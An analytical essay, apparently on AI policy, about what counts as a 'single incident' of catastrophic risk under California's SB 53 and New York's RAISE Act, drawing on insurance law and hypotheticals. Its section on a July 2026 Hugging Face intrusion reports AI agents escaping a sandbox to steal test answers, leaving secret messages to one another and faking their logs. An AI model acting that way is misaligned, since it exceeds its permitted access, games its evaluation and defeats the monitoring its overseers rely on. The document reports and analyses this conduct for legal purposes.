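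"Directly caused" fits these deaths least well, because an illness killed each patient and the patient chose to follow the advice. The model's contribution to any one death is not substantial either, although 5,000 deaths are substantial in total. "Materially contribute" could most easily cover them, because the laws set a combined threshold of more than 50 people and do not require anyone to identify the victims. A regulator could argue that 5,000 extra deaths are obviously material.

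The developer could answer that 9 per cent is a minor share, and that patients, doctors and the illnesses were responsible for the rest. The New York State Senate's text expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm.

Proving the increase would also be difficult, because it would require knowing that there would otherwise have been 50,000 deaths. People who ask a chatbot about symptoms are likely to be sicker than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. An extra 5,000 deaths would stand out from random variation, which would usually be a few hundred for 50,000 independent deaths.

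### A model that gives harmful medical advice

The same example can be tested against the remaining filters. Suppose the model is a released frontier model that too often tells people with early signs of sepsis or a heart attack to wait. Nobody at the company intended this, but 5,000 people die as a result over a year.

| Filter | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States' casualty figure | Met, if the deaths can be added together | 5,000 is 100 times the figure |
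| States' listed conduct | Almost certainly not met | No weapon, listed crime or escape from control |
| States' exclusion for public information | Could apply | Similar bad advice may be online, but not tailored to the user |
| States' other exclusions | Probably do not apply | No federal activity, and the harm is not a fall in share values |
| "Materially contribute" | Arguable | Large in total, small for each person |
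| OpenAI: plausible and severe | Probably met | The path to harm is clear and thousands die |
| OpenAI: measurable and net new | Doubtful | Deaths depend on use, and bad health advice is not new |
| OpenAI: instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not met | The company can correct the model as deaths accumulate |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No matching category | An honest mistake is not "strategic distortion" of behaviour |
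| Meta's framework | Not met | The harm is gradual and matches no listed outcome |
| Anthropic's 2023 "directly caused" | Doubtful | Illness and the patient's own decision come in between |

The case falls outside both laws because it involves none of the conduct they list, so there is no need to decide whether 5,000 deaths in 5,000 places are a single incident. The clause on unsupervised crimes comes closest, since nobody at the company checks each answer and one could say that the model acts without meaningful oversight. But a doctor who gave the same advice in good faith would normally face a malpractice claim, or in an extreme case a manslaughter charge, and neither is on the list. The model is doing the job the company released it to do, although badly, so it has not evaded anyone's control either.

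OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, but its tests look for dangerous abilities, and the harm from bad medical advice comes from a lack of ability. A model that knew more medicine would presumably make fewer mistakes. Researchers could test the accuracy of its advice, but a bad result would not show that the model had become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Deaths could rise even as the model improved. For example, they would increase by half if its error rate halved while the number of people relying on it tripled.

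Even with the same advice and the same number of deaths, the result would be different if the model had learned to recognise seriously ill people and deliberately told them to stay at home so that they would die. A human who did that could be guilty of murder, and the model would have acted without supervision, so the conduct would probably be on the states' list. Lawyers would then have to argue about whether the deaths arose from a single incident.

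## What counts as a single incident

Both state laws count only harm "arising from a single incident", but neither defines "incident". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines twelve other terms, and the New York State Senate's text defines sixteen. Both laws do define a "critical safety incident", which is an event that a developer must report. But one kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the definition of catastrophic risk uses the undefined phrase "single incident".

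In both states, the form for reporting a critical safety incident has to include the incident's date. This is weak evidence that an incident is something that happens on a particular day rather than a pattern that builds up over a year, because a developer could give the day on which a longer problem began.

The clause doesn't limit how long the harm takes or how far it spreads. If a model helped somebody release a pathogen once, and the disease killed people in thirty countries over the following year, all of those deaths would arise from one release. Harm with many starting points is more difficult, because the definition then depends on the largest incident rather than the total. Suppose that 5,000 deaths are split evenly across incidents. With 99 incidents, each would kill just over 50 people and meet the definition, but with 100, each would kill exactly 50 and none would meet it, because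 the definition requires more than 50.

### Two ways to read the sentence

The definition of catastrophic risk gives a casualty figure or a property damage figure, followed by the condition "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The list after it covers weapons, unsupervised crimes and escapes from control. The grammar leaves open whether the condition applies only to the property damage or to the casualties as well.

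On the first reading, more than 50 deaths to which a model materially contributes could count, regardless of how many incidents caused them. This reading is supported by the rule of the last antecedent, a rule of thumb in American courts that a limiting phrase normally applies only to the words just before it. The US Supreme Court relied on the rule in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), where a law listed three kinds of sexual offence and ended with the words "involving a minor or ward". The Court held that those words limited only the third offence. The lack of a comma before "arising" in SB 53 also supports this reading. In *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), California's Supreme Court treated a comma before the limiting phrase as evidence that the phrase applies to everything earlier in the list.

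The second reading is still much stronger, because the list of conduct that follows applies to the incident. If the incident limits only property damage, the list does too, and the deaths would need no listed cause. A model's bad medical advice would then be a catastrophic risk once it had contributed to 51 deaths, while a $2 billion theft would have to meet every condition on the list. The list also includes murder and assault, which are crimes against people and would be odd to name only as ways of damaging property. Courts can set aside the last-antecedent rule when the sense of the whole law requires it, and here it probably does.

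The list of conduct and the word "single" are in the same phrase, which rules out a compromise reading where the list applies to both kinds of harm but "single" applies only to property.

Published summaries differ on whether "in a single incident" applies to deaths as well as property damage, mostly without discussing the question. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, puts the phrase after both figures, so it applies to both. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has a comma between the casualty figure and the property figure, so the phrase applies only to property damage. The comma is more likely an accident of paraphrase than a legal opinion.

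Courts have had little chance to settle the matter because California's law is less than a year old and New York's is not yet in force. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so a developer's critics cannot force a ruling by seeking them. But a California employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could sue, and a judge might then have to decide whether the danger came from a catastrophic risk. The rest of this section assumes the second reading, under which deaths, too, must arise from a single incident.

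### Drafts that allowed for repeated harm

Earlier bills in both states covered repeated harm more broadly. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, so the changes in wording between them are unlikely to be an oversight.

| Bill and version | Wording on repetition | Harm it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | "a single incident or multiple related incidents" | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
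| SB 1047, June 2024 | "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents" | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | None | No limit to one incident |
| SB 53, July 2025 | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | All listed kinds of harm |
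| SB 53, final, and RAISE Act, amended | "a single incident" | All listed kinds of harm |

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mentioned incidents only in its clause on cyberattacks. Nothing in its clauses on weapons and on a model's autonomous crimes stopped a regulator from adding up the damage from many crimes. The June wording comes from a committee summary, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill passed in August dropped the word "related". It referred to a "series" of attacks, which still implies some connection between them, but perhaps a looser one. It also kept a clause for other grave harms of comparable severity, which could have covered some cases that the listed harms missed.

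New York's original RAISE Act also left open whether casualties from separate incidents could be added together, because it had no single-incident clause. It covered "critical harm", which a developer's model had to cause or materially enable through a weapon or an unsupervised crime. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition by adding a single-incident clause but widened it by lowering the casualty threshold from 100. An attack that killed 60 people meets the new definition but not the old one. Ten separate attacks that killed 20 people each, 200 in total, could have met the old definition but fail the new one unless they count as a single incident.

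In July 2025, SB 53 covered harm arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A long-running fraud is almost by definition a scheme. By September, legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", leaving only "a single incident".

A developer would rely heavily on this deletion. Courts often treat words removed from a bill as something legislators rejected, and the deletion would be hard to explain if "incident" already included a scheme. A regulator could reply that the legislators were shortening the definition and thought the extra words added nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis doesn't settle the question. It lists ways legislators had narrowed the bill to answer opponents, including "narrowing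 and refining various definitions", but doesn't mention this change. In the opening summaries of both analyses, the committee described catastrophic risks as those that would cause a given number of deaths or $1 billion in damage, and left out the single-incident clause.

The regulator could also cite the legislative findings in SB 53 to support a broad reading of "incident", but they are too general to outweigh the deletion of a phrase that would have covered the point in dispute. One finding is that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the effects of AI after release, and another refers to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

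The footnote that defines severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not say whether the casualties or losses must come from one event, so it does not prevent the company from adding up separate incidents. The framework's other criteria make that harder, particularly the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

### How insurance law counts losses

Insurance lawyers have argued about a similar question for decades. Many policies set a maximum payment and a deductible (the part of a loss the customer bears) for each "occurrence", so a great deal of money can depend on whether a string of losses counts as one occurrence or several. Courts have mainly either asked whether the losses have a common cause or counted the separate events in which they happened.

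The largest dispute was over the World Trade Center. A group led by the developer Larry Silverstein leased the buildings seven weeks before September 11, 2001, and insured them for about $3.55 billion per occurrence. Two hijacked aircraft hit the two towers about 17 minutes apart. The insurers owed at most $3.55 billion if the attack was one occurrence, but could owe about $7.1 billion if it was two.

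The answer depended on the wording each insurer had accepted. Some had accepted a form that treated all losses from one cause, or from "one series of similar causes", as one occurrence. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the attacks were plainly one occurrence under that form. Other insurers were bound by terms that did not define "occurrence". The court found the undefined term ambiguous and left the question to a jury, which decided in December 2004 that nine insurers faced two occurrences. Silverstein's group could then collect at most about $4.6 billion, and the parties settled the remaining disputes in 2007 for a total of about $4.55 billion.

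So the same two crashes were one occurrence for some insurers and two for others. The AI laws resemble the second group of policies because they also leave their key word undefined. If anything, "incident" is closer in ordinary English to a separate event than "occurrence" is. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained that an event happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way", while a cause can be much broader, such as a continuing state of affairs or a failure to act. On that view, a developer's weak safeguards could cause many incidents without being an incident themselves.

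Courts also count incidents differently in the two states whose AI laws use the same wording. When an insurance policy doesn't define the term, New York's courts identify the event that caused the injury, then ask how close the losses were in time and place and whether one unbroken chain of causes connects them. New York's highest court counted two accidents when heavy rain brought down the walls of two neighbouring buildings about an hour apart, but one when a car struck an oncoming vehicle and bounced into another. In 2007, in a case about people allegedly made ill by asbestos in General Electric's turbines, it counted each person's exposure separately because the exposures had happened at different times and places. The company had argued that all the claims stemmed from its single failure to warn.

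California's courts have been more willing to look at the underlying cause. In *EOTT Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance Co.* (1996), a state appeals court held that hundreds of separate thefts of diesel fuel from one company could be one occurrence if they were all part of one organised scheme.

None of these decisions would bind a judge interpreting an AI law. They concern private contracts, and in some the court chose the meaning that the parties had probably intended. But a judge faced with an undefined word might well find them useful, and the same sentence could quite possibly cover more in California than in New York.

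### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two air crashes illustrate the difference, although neither involved a frontier model. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed the software so that one faulty sensor could trigger it.

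If the design flaw defines the incident, there was one incident with 346 deaths. If each crash counts separately, there were two, more than four months apart and on different continents. The choice makes no difference at a threshold of 50 deaths, because each crash exceeds it. At a threshold of 200, the crashes would qualify only if they were counted together.

The choice would also matter at a threshold of 50 deaths if the aircraft had been smaller. Suppose the same flaw had brought down ten commuter planes over a few years, killing 35 people each time. The total would be 350 deaths, slightly more than in the real crashes, but no single crash would reach 50. The deaths would meet the threshold only if crashes caused by the same flaw counted as one incident.

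Even under the common-cause test, the two real crashes might not count as one incident. Investigators found that the sensor on the Lion Air plane had been badly calibrated during a repair, and the sensor on the Ethiopian plane failed for a different reason. Boeing and regulators also chose not to ground the aircraft in the months between the crashes. A court that looked for the most immediate cause could find a different one in each case. A court can add together more harm if it is willing to trace the causes further back.

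The wording of the AI laws makes it harder to count the design as the incident. The laws refer to "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so the incident is something the model does, not an earlier mistake by the developer. In the crashes, the analogous incident would more naturally be an aircraft's dive than the decision to rely on one sensor.

### Four hypothetical cases

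The four cases below vary in how closely the injuries are connected. In the first two, a frontier model acts without meaningful human supervision, which is a condition the laws set for cyberattacks and thefts.

| Case | Common-cause test | Separate-events test | Could the total qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading malware destroys $10 billion of data and equipment | One incident | Probably one incident | Yes |
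| One autonomous agent defrauds 100,000 people of $15,000 each | One incident of $1.5 billion | 100,000 incidents of $15,000 | Yes on the first test, no on the second |
| One faulty model update leads to 2,000 deaths in separate homes | One incident with 2,000 deaths | 2,000 incidents with one death each | No, unless the model also does something on the laws' list |
| Sixty unrelated people misuse a model to make chemical weapons and kill 90 people in all | Probably 60 incidents | 60 incidents | Almost certainly not |

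Malware is the easiest case. It may infect thousands of companies in dozens of countries, but each infection leads to the next, much as the car in the New York case bounced from one vehicle into another. Few people would describe NotPetya as thousands of separate incidents, though a developer could argue that each victim suffered its own. The result could change if the model released a second version a month later to get round a security fix. If each release destroyed $600 million of property, the total would be $1.2 billion, but neither release alone would reach $1 billion. A court would have to decide whether the second release was a new attack or a continuation of the first.

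The fraud case is the most evenly balanced. Theft by false pretense is on the laws' list, and the $1.5 billion total is well above the $1 billion threshold. But at $15,000 a victim, a single incident has to include at least 66,667 people to exceed that threshold. Under the common-cause test, the thefts easily count as one incident, because the agent followed a single plan, as the diesel thieves did, and may have used nearly the same script on everyone. Under the other test, they look like separate incidents, because each victim had a separate conversation, believed a separate lie and made a separate payment.

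California theft law has precedents both for combining related acts and for counting them separately. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), the state's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to combine several small thefts into one larger crime when the thief had acted on a single plan. In *People v. Whitmer* (2014), it held that a person who commits distinct thefts under a single plan can be guilty of a separate crime for each.

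The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" probably favors the developer, because those words described exactly this kind of fraud. A regulator would have a stronger case if the thefts happened close together. If the agent broke into one bank and emptied 70,000 accounts in an afternoon, almost anybody would call the $1.05 billion loss one incident, but the same amount taken through a year of conversation might never count as one.

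If a person is behind the fraud, evidence that the 100,000 thefts are a single incident could weaken the regulator's case that the conduct is on the list. The best evidence that the thefts belong together would often be that one criminal planned them all and used the agent to carry them out. But the more closely that criminal directed the agent, the harder it would be to claim that the agent acted without meaningful human oversight. Both conditions would most likely be met if the criminal set the agent a general goal and then left it alone.

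In the third case, a developer updates its model, and the new version gives dangerously wrong advice about medicines. Over three months, 2,000 people die in their own homes. Under the common-cause test, the update looks like a single incident, with a specific date and a developer clearly responsible for it. New York's asbestos decision suggests more than one incident, since those claimants also shared one alleged corporate failure but were affected in different places and at different times. The statutory wording also weighs against a single incident, because the developer, not the model, releases the update.

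The counting would not matter much in that example, because honest but bad advice is not on the laws' list. It would matter if the update caused the model to do something that is on the list. Suppose the update led AI agents on users' computers to ignore commands to stop, and they went on to delete $2 billion worth of files. The agents would arguably have evaded their users' control, and the case could then depend on whether there was one incident or many. Even a court that counted by events would have good reason to see one incident if all the agents failed within hours, as computers did after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. It would have much less reason if they failed one at a time over several months.

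In the fourth case, the model gives expert-level help with chemical weapons, which is central to both laws, and the 90 deaths are well above the casualty figure. But the 60 attackers have never met, and they choose their own victims. They share only the model and whatever weakness in its safeguards let them get help. Under the House of Lords' broad idea of a cause, that weakness could count as the common cause, and an insurance policy written in those terms might well combine the losses. Calling the attacks "a single incident" is a real strain, however, because each attacker's decision to kill breaks the chain of causation between the developer's mistake and the deaths. The statutory words also refer to the model giving help, which it did on 60 separate occasions.

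Under the law, one attacker who killed 51 people with a model's help would have caused a catastrophe, but 60 attackers who killed 90 people in total in separate attacks would not. The developer's safeguards would arguably have failed worse in the second case, since they failed 60 times. The difference matters less when developers assess a model before release, because a model that can reliably help 60 people make chemical weapons could probably help one of them kill more than 50. The risk of that larger attack would bring the model within the definition, even though the smaller attacks would not.

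New York could settle at least some of this without a lawsuit. The New York State Senate's text creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and allows it to adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The office could define an incident, for instance by explaining when linked attacks by one agent count together, although it could hardly remove the word "single" from the law. California's Department of Technology has a narrower role. Each year it recommends updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not of catastrophic risk. A change to that definition would probably have to come from the courts or the legislature. Until then, developers will be the first to interpret "single incident", because they write their own thresholds.

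## Which duties depend on the threshold and which do not

Most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. But developers must report two of the four kinds of incident even if they involve only one death or injury. A developer would have to report a single death caused by a model that had escaped control, but might not have to report thousands of separate deaths linked to ordinary use.

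### What the definition controls

Both laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and California uses the same definition. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore limits what the whole framework must cover, including the parts on capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the company's response to incidents.

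| Duty | Who has it | Does it depend on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments by the time a new model is released | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about the risk or its management | All frontier developers | Yes |
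| Make no materially false statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Yes, through the framework |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | No |
| File ownership and contact details and help pay for the regulator (New York only) | Large frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Partly |

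A developer can meet these duties without assessing whether its model gives dangerous medical advice. If the developer falsely claimed that the advice was safe, it would probably not break the ban on false statements unless the claim also concerned catastrophic risk or its framework. Laws against deceptive advertising might still apply, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves duties under other laws.

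A company might bring smaller harms within the law by writing them into its framework, since both laws require it to follow its framework. For example, OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, although manipulation isn't on the states' list of conduct. If OpenAI broke a commitment on manipulation, an attorney general could argue that it had failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could answer that the document is also meant to comply with European law, and that only the parts about catastrophic risk count as its framework in California.

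Even for catastrophic risks, the duties mostly concern disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law specifies a safeguard or forbids the release of a dangerous model, so any such requirement has to come from the developer's own framework. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation. New York's go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

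### Employees who report a smaller harm

SB 53 also protects "covered employees" who warn of danger. These are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the Labor Code section that FindLaw reproduces, a developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

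Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors normally receive a summary every quarter, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees.

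The casualty figure makes this protection hard to rely on. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law research organisation LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to report. LawAI also worries that the single-incident clause might exclude hundreds of deaths if a model threatened those lives through separate channels and at different times. An engineer with early evidence of a problem could hardly know how many people it would kill, or whether a court would treat the deaths as a single incident.

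For smaller harms, California employees have an older protection, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It covers all employees, in every industry, and sets no minimum amount of harm, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking a law. SB 53 made this protection more useful by placing new legal duties on AI companies, because section 1102.5 also protects employees who report violations of those duties.

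| What the employee reports to the state | Covered employee | Other employee |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of an attack by an unsupervised model that would kill 51 people | Protected | Protected only if the company is also breaking a law |
| Failure to report one death from loss of control | Protected | Protected |
| A false statement about the company's framework | Protected | Protected |
| Many separate deaths from bad advice, with no law broken | Not protected by these provisions | Not protected by these provisions |

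It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone working on information security, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Contractors have neither protection unless a court treats them as employees. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53 before it passed, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

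The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but workers in New York may be better protected than those in California. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of dangers to public health and safety even if nobody has broken a law. Significant harm to one person can be enough to qualify. Someone who warned the authorities about a model's medical advice might have protection in New York but not in California.

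Company policies fill only part of the gap. Anthropic protects staff who report that it has not followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an update published in March 2026 lets them ask informally about possible violations. Meta has a general complaints policy and is developing a process similar to Anthropic's for breaches of its framework and for public dangers arising from catastrophic risk. But the AI-specific channels are tied to the frameworks, so they may not cover harms that the frameworks leave out.

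### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Both laws require developers to report the same four kinds of incident:

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | One death or bodily injury | The harm must result from the access, change or theft |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The harm must meet the rest of the definition |
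| Loss of control of a model | One death or bodily injury | The loss of control must cause the harm |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None | The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must not come from a test designed to elicit it |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. If criminals stole them and used copies to injure people one at a time in different countries, the first injury would make the theft reportable, whether or not the injuries counted as a single incident. The laws can therefore cover scattered harm if it comes from a theft or a loss of control.

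A model theft that injures nobody isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, even if a hostile government now has the model. The bill was broader before amendments that, according to the committee's analysis, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control before anyone is hurt, because by the time an incident causes mass casualties, the government and the public will already know about it.

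The hypothetical model whose bad medical advice kills 5,000 people in a year probably fits none of the four categories. Nobody has stolen its weights, it has not deceived its developer, and mistaken advice is not on the list of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. The only remaining category is loss of control, which neither law defines.

OpenAI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The developer in the medical example can still change the model or switch it off, but a regulator could argue that a company that repeatedly fails to stop its model from giving dangerous advice cannot reliably direct it. If a court agreed, one death would be enough, without counting the other 4,999. But almost any persistent defect would then count as a loss of control, which is probably much broader than legislators intended. Meta's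 narrower definition would exclude the case because it requires that humans cannot feasibly regain control.

There is a reasonable case for reporting a single death from loss of control. It may be an early sign of a much larger danger, whereas one death from bad advice resembles the product failures that courts and other regulators already handle. But this doesn't explain why 5,000 deaths from bad advice should never become reportable, particularly when a report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

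### Deadlines and published data

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

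These deadlines apply to incidents, not to every catastrophic risk a company discovers. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require a developer to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger before harm occurs. The office may learn of some dangers from developers' summaries of risk from internal use. Otherwise, a developer must report a danger that has caused no harm only if it involves the kind of deception listed in the table.

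Members of the public can submit reports in both states. A hospital that saw a pattern of deaths could send one, but would have to explain why the pattern qualified. The state agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

No official count of incidents in California appears to be public yet. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts reports confidentially, according to its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both will give anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents each office has reviewed. Deaths from ordinary use would therefore not be counted unless they fitted one of the four categories of critical safety incident.

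### Why company frameworks don't add up past harm

A company could keep its own running total of the harm from separate incidents over the past year and promise to strengthen its safeguards once the total reached a set limit. Neither OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework nor the second version of Meta's framework contains such a rule.

The frameworks' triggers are test results and judgements about what a model can do. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and Meta assesses the model before adding safeguards. Suppose a released model played a part in 400 incidents that each killed five people. The 2,000 deaths would not by themselves move the model into a higher tier, but they would matter if they showed that it had an ability testers had missed.

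The frameworks are meant to prevent disasters, and a running total of harm would be useless against a first biological attack that killed thousands. It would be more useful for harms that build up, but it would need reliable information that companies often don't have about what happened to users and how much the model contributed.

Both frameworks allow past incidents to change an assessment. Meta says it would update the published report on a model's risks if the model "was involved in a major incident". It doesn't define "major", but this is only one example of a change that materially alters its earlier assessment, so a pattern of smaller incidents could perhaps qualify too. Meta also uses serious incidents and near misses to look for new catastrophic outcomes, but these must meet its existing criteria, which would probably still exclude a gradual harm.

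OpenAI uses post-release monitoring and incident investigations as evidence in its risk assessments. For models covered by EU law, it may update its risk report after a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The number of people harmed by a model could therefore keep rising as more people use it without leading to an update at the six-month review, though the separate provision for serious incidents might still lead to one.

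OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan has "a broad scope" that includes incidents the law does not require the company to report. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators or the press. Its investigators then look for the root cause and the extent of the harm, so they could find that hundreds of small incidents came from one fault. But the framework sets no number of incidents or amount of harm at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards. Unless the law requires a report, OpenAI decides whether to tell anyone outside the company.

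Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". This could reveal a total risk that Anthropic would miss if it assessed each model separately. The reports estimate risk but do not count the people the models have harmed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early public test of the reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

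Nothing reported suggests that anyone died or was injured, so the incident could not qualify under the laws' categories for loss of control or for stolen or altered weights, even though OpenAI's models had plainly gone beyond their permitted limits. There was also nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deception could still apply.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, examined its conditions one by one. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but it was not then public whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. The hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk". The financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt, so they saw only a distant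 connection between the incident and an event large enough to meet the legal definition. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. The simpler explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, overstates this exclusion. If the models had injured someone after escaping, the test would not have excused OpenAI from reporting the injury.

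California officials also concluded that the incident was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

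The case for reporting became stronger after the hearing, when METR's investigators reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring than stealing test answers does. A regulator could also argue that the incident showed increased catastrophic risk, because the laws list both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control as dangerous conduct. The regulator would still have to show that the increase was material, and the laws provide no baseline for measuring it. The state's conclusion is defensible, but it was less clear-cut for the deception category than for the other three.

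It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent California a formal report anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say whether these included the Office of Emergency Services. The office would normally keep a report confidential, so the lack of a public one is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't file one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack, which he can pursue whether or not the hack was a critical safety incident.

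Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York's law would probably not have changed the result if it had been in force, because its reporting categories are the same as SB 53's and its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents in those categories.

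Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The law does not make a series of such break-ins reportable when each one falls below the threshold.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of a months-long breakout by its agents before the hack. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, so the breakout presumably mattered because of what it revealed about the models and the company's controls.

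The Next Web reported that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The test sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and the Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly meet it, but bad medical advice would not, even if it killed many people.

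The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no such amendment appears to have passed. Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent AI audits in September. As CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them, they create standards and a state registry for auditors but don't change which incidents a developer must report.

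## Widespread harms that fall below the figures

Diffuse harm consists of many small harms, spread over many people or incidents, that may add up to a large total. The deaths from bad medical advice discussed above are an invented example, but large counts now exist for three real ones: signs of suicidal planning and psychosis among ChatGPT users, sexualised images of real people made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and fraud complaints that mention AI. None of these harms meets the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York, though the reasons differ.

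### Suicidal planning and psychosis among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The third column below applies its estimates to 800 million weekly users, the total that the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used at the time.

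| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
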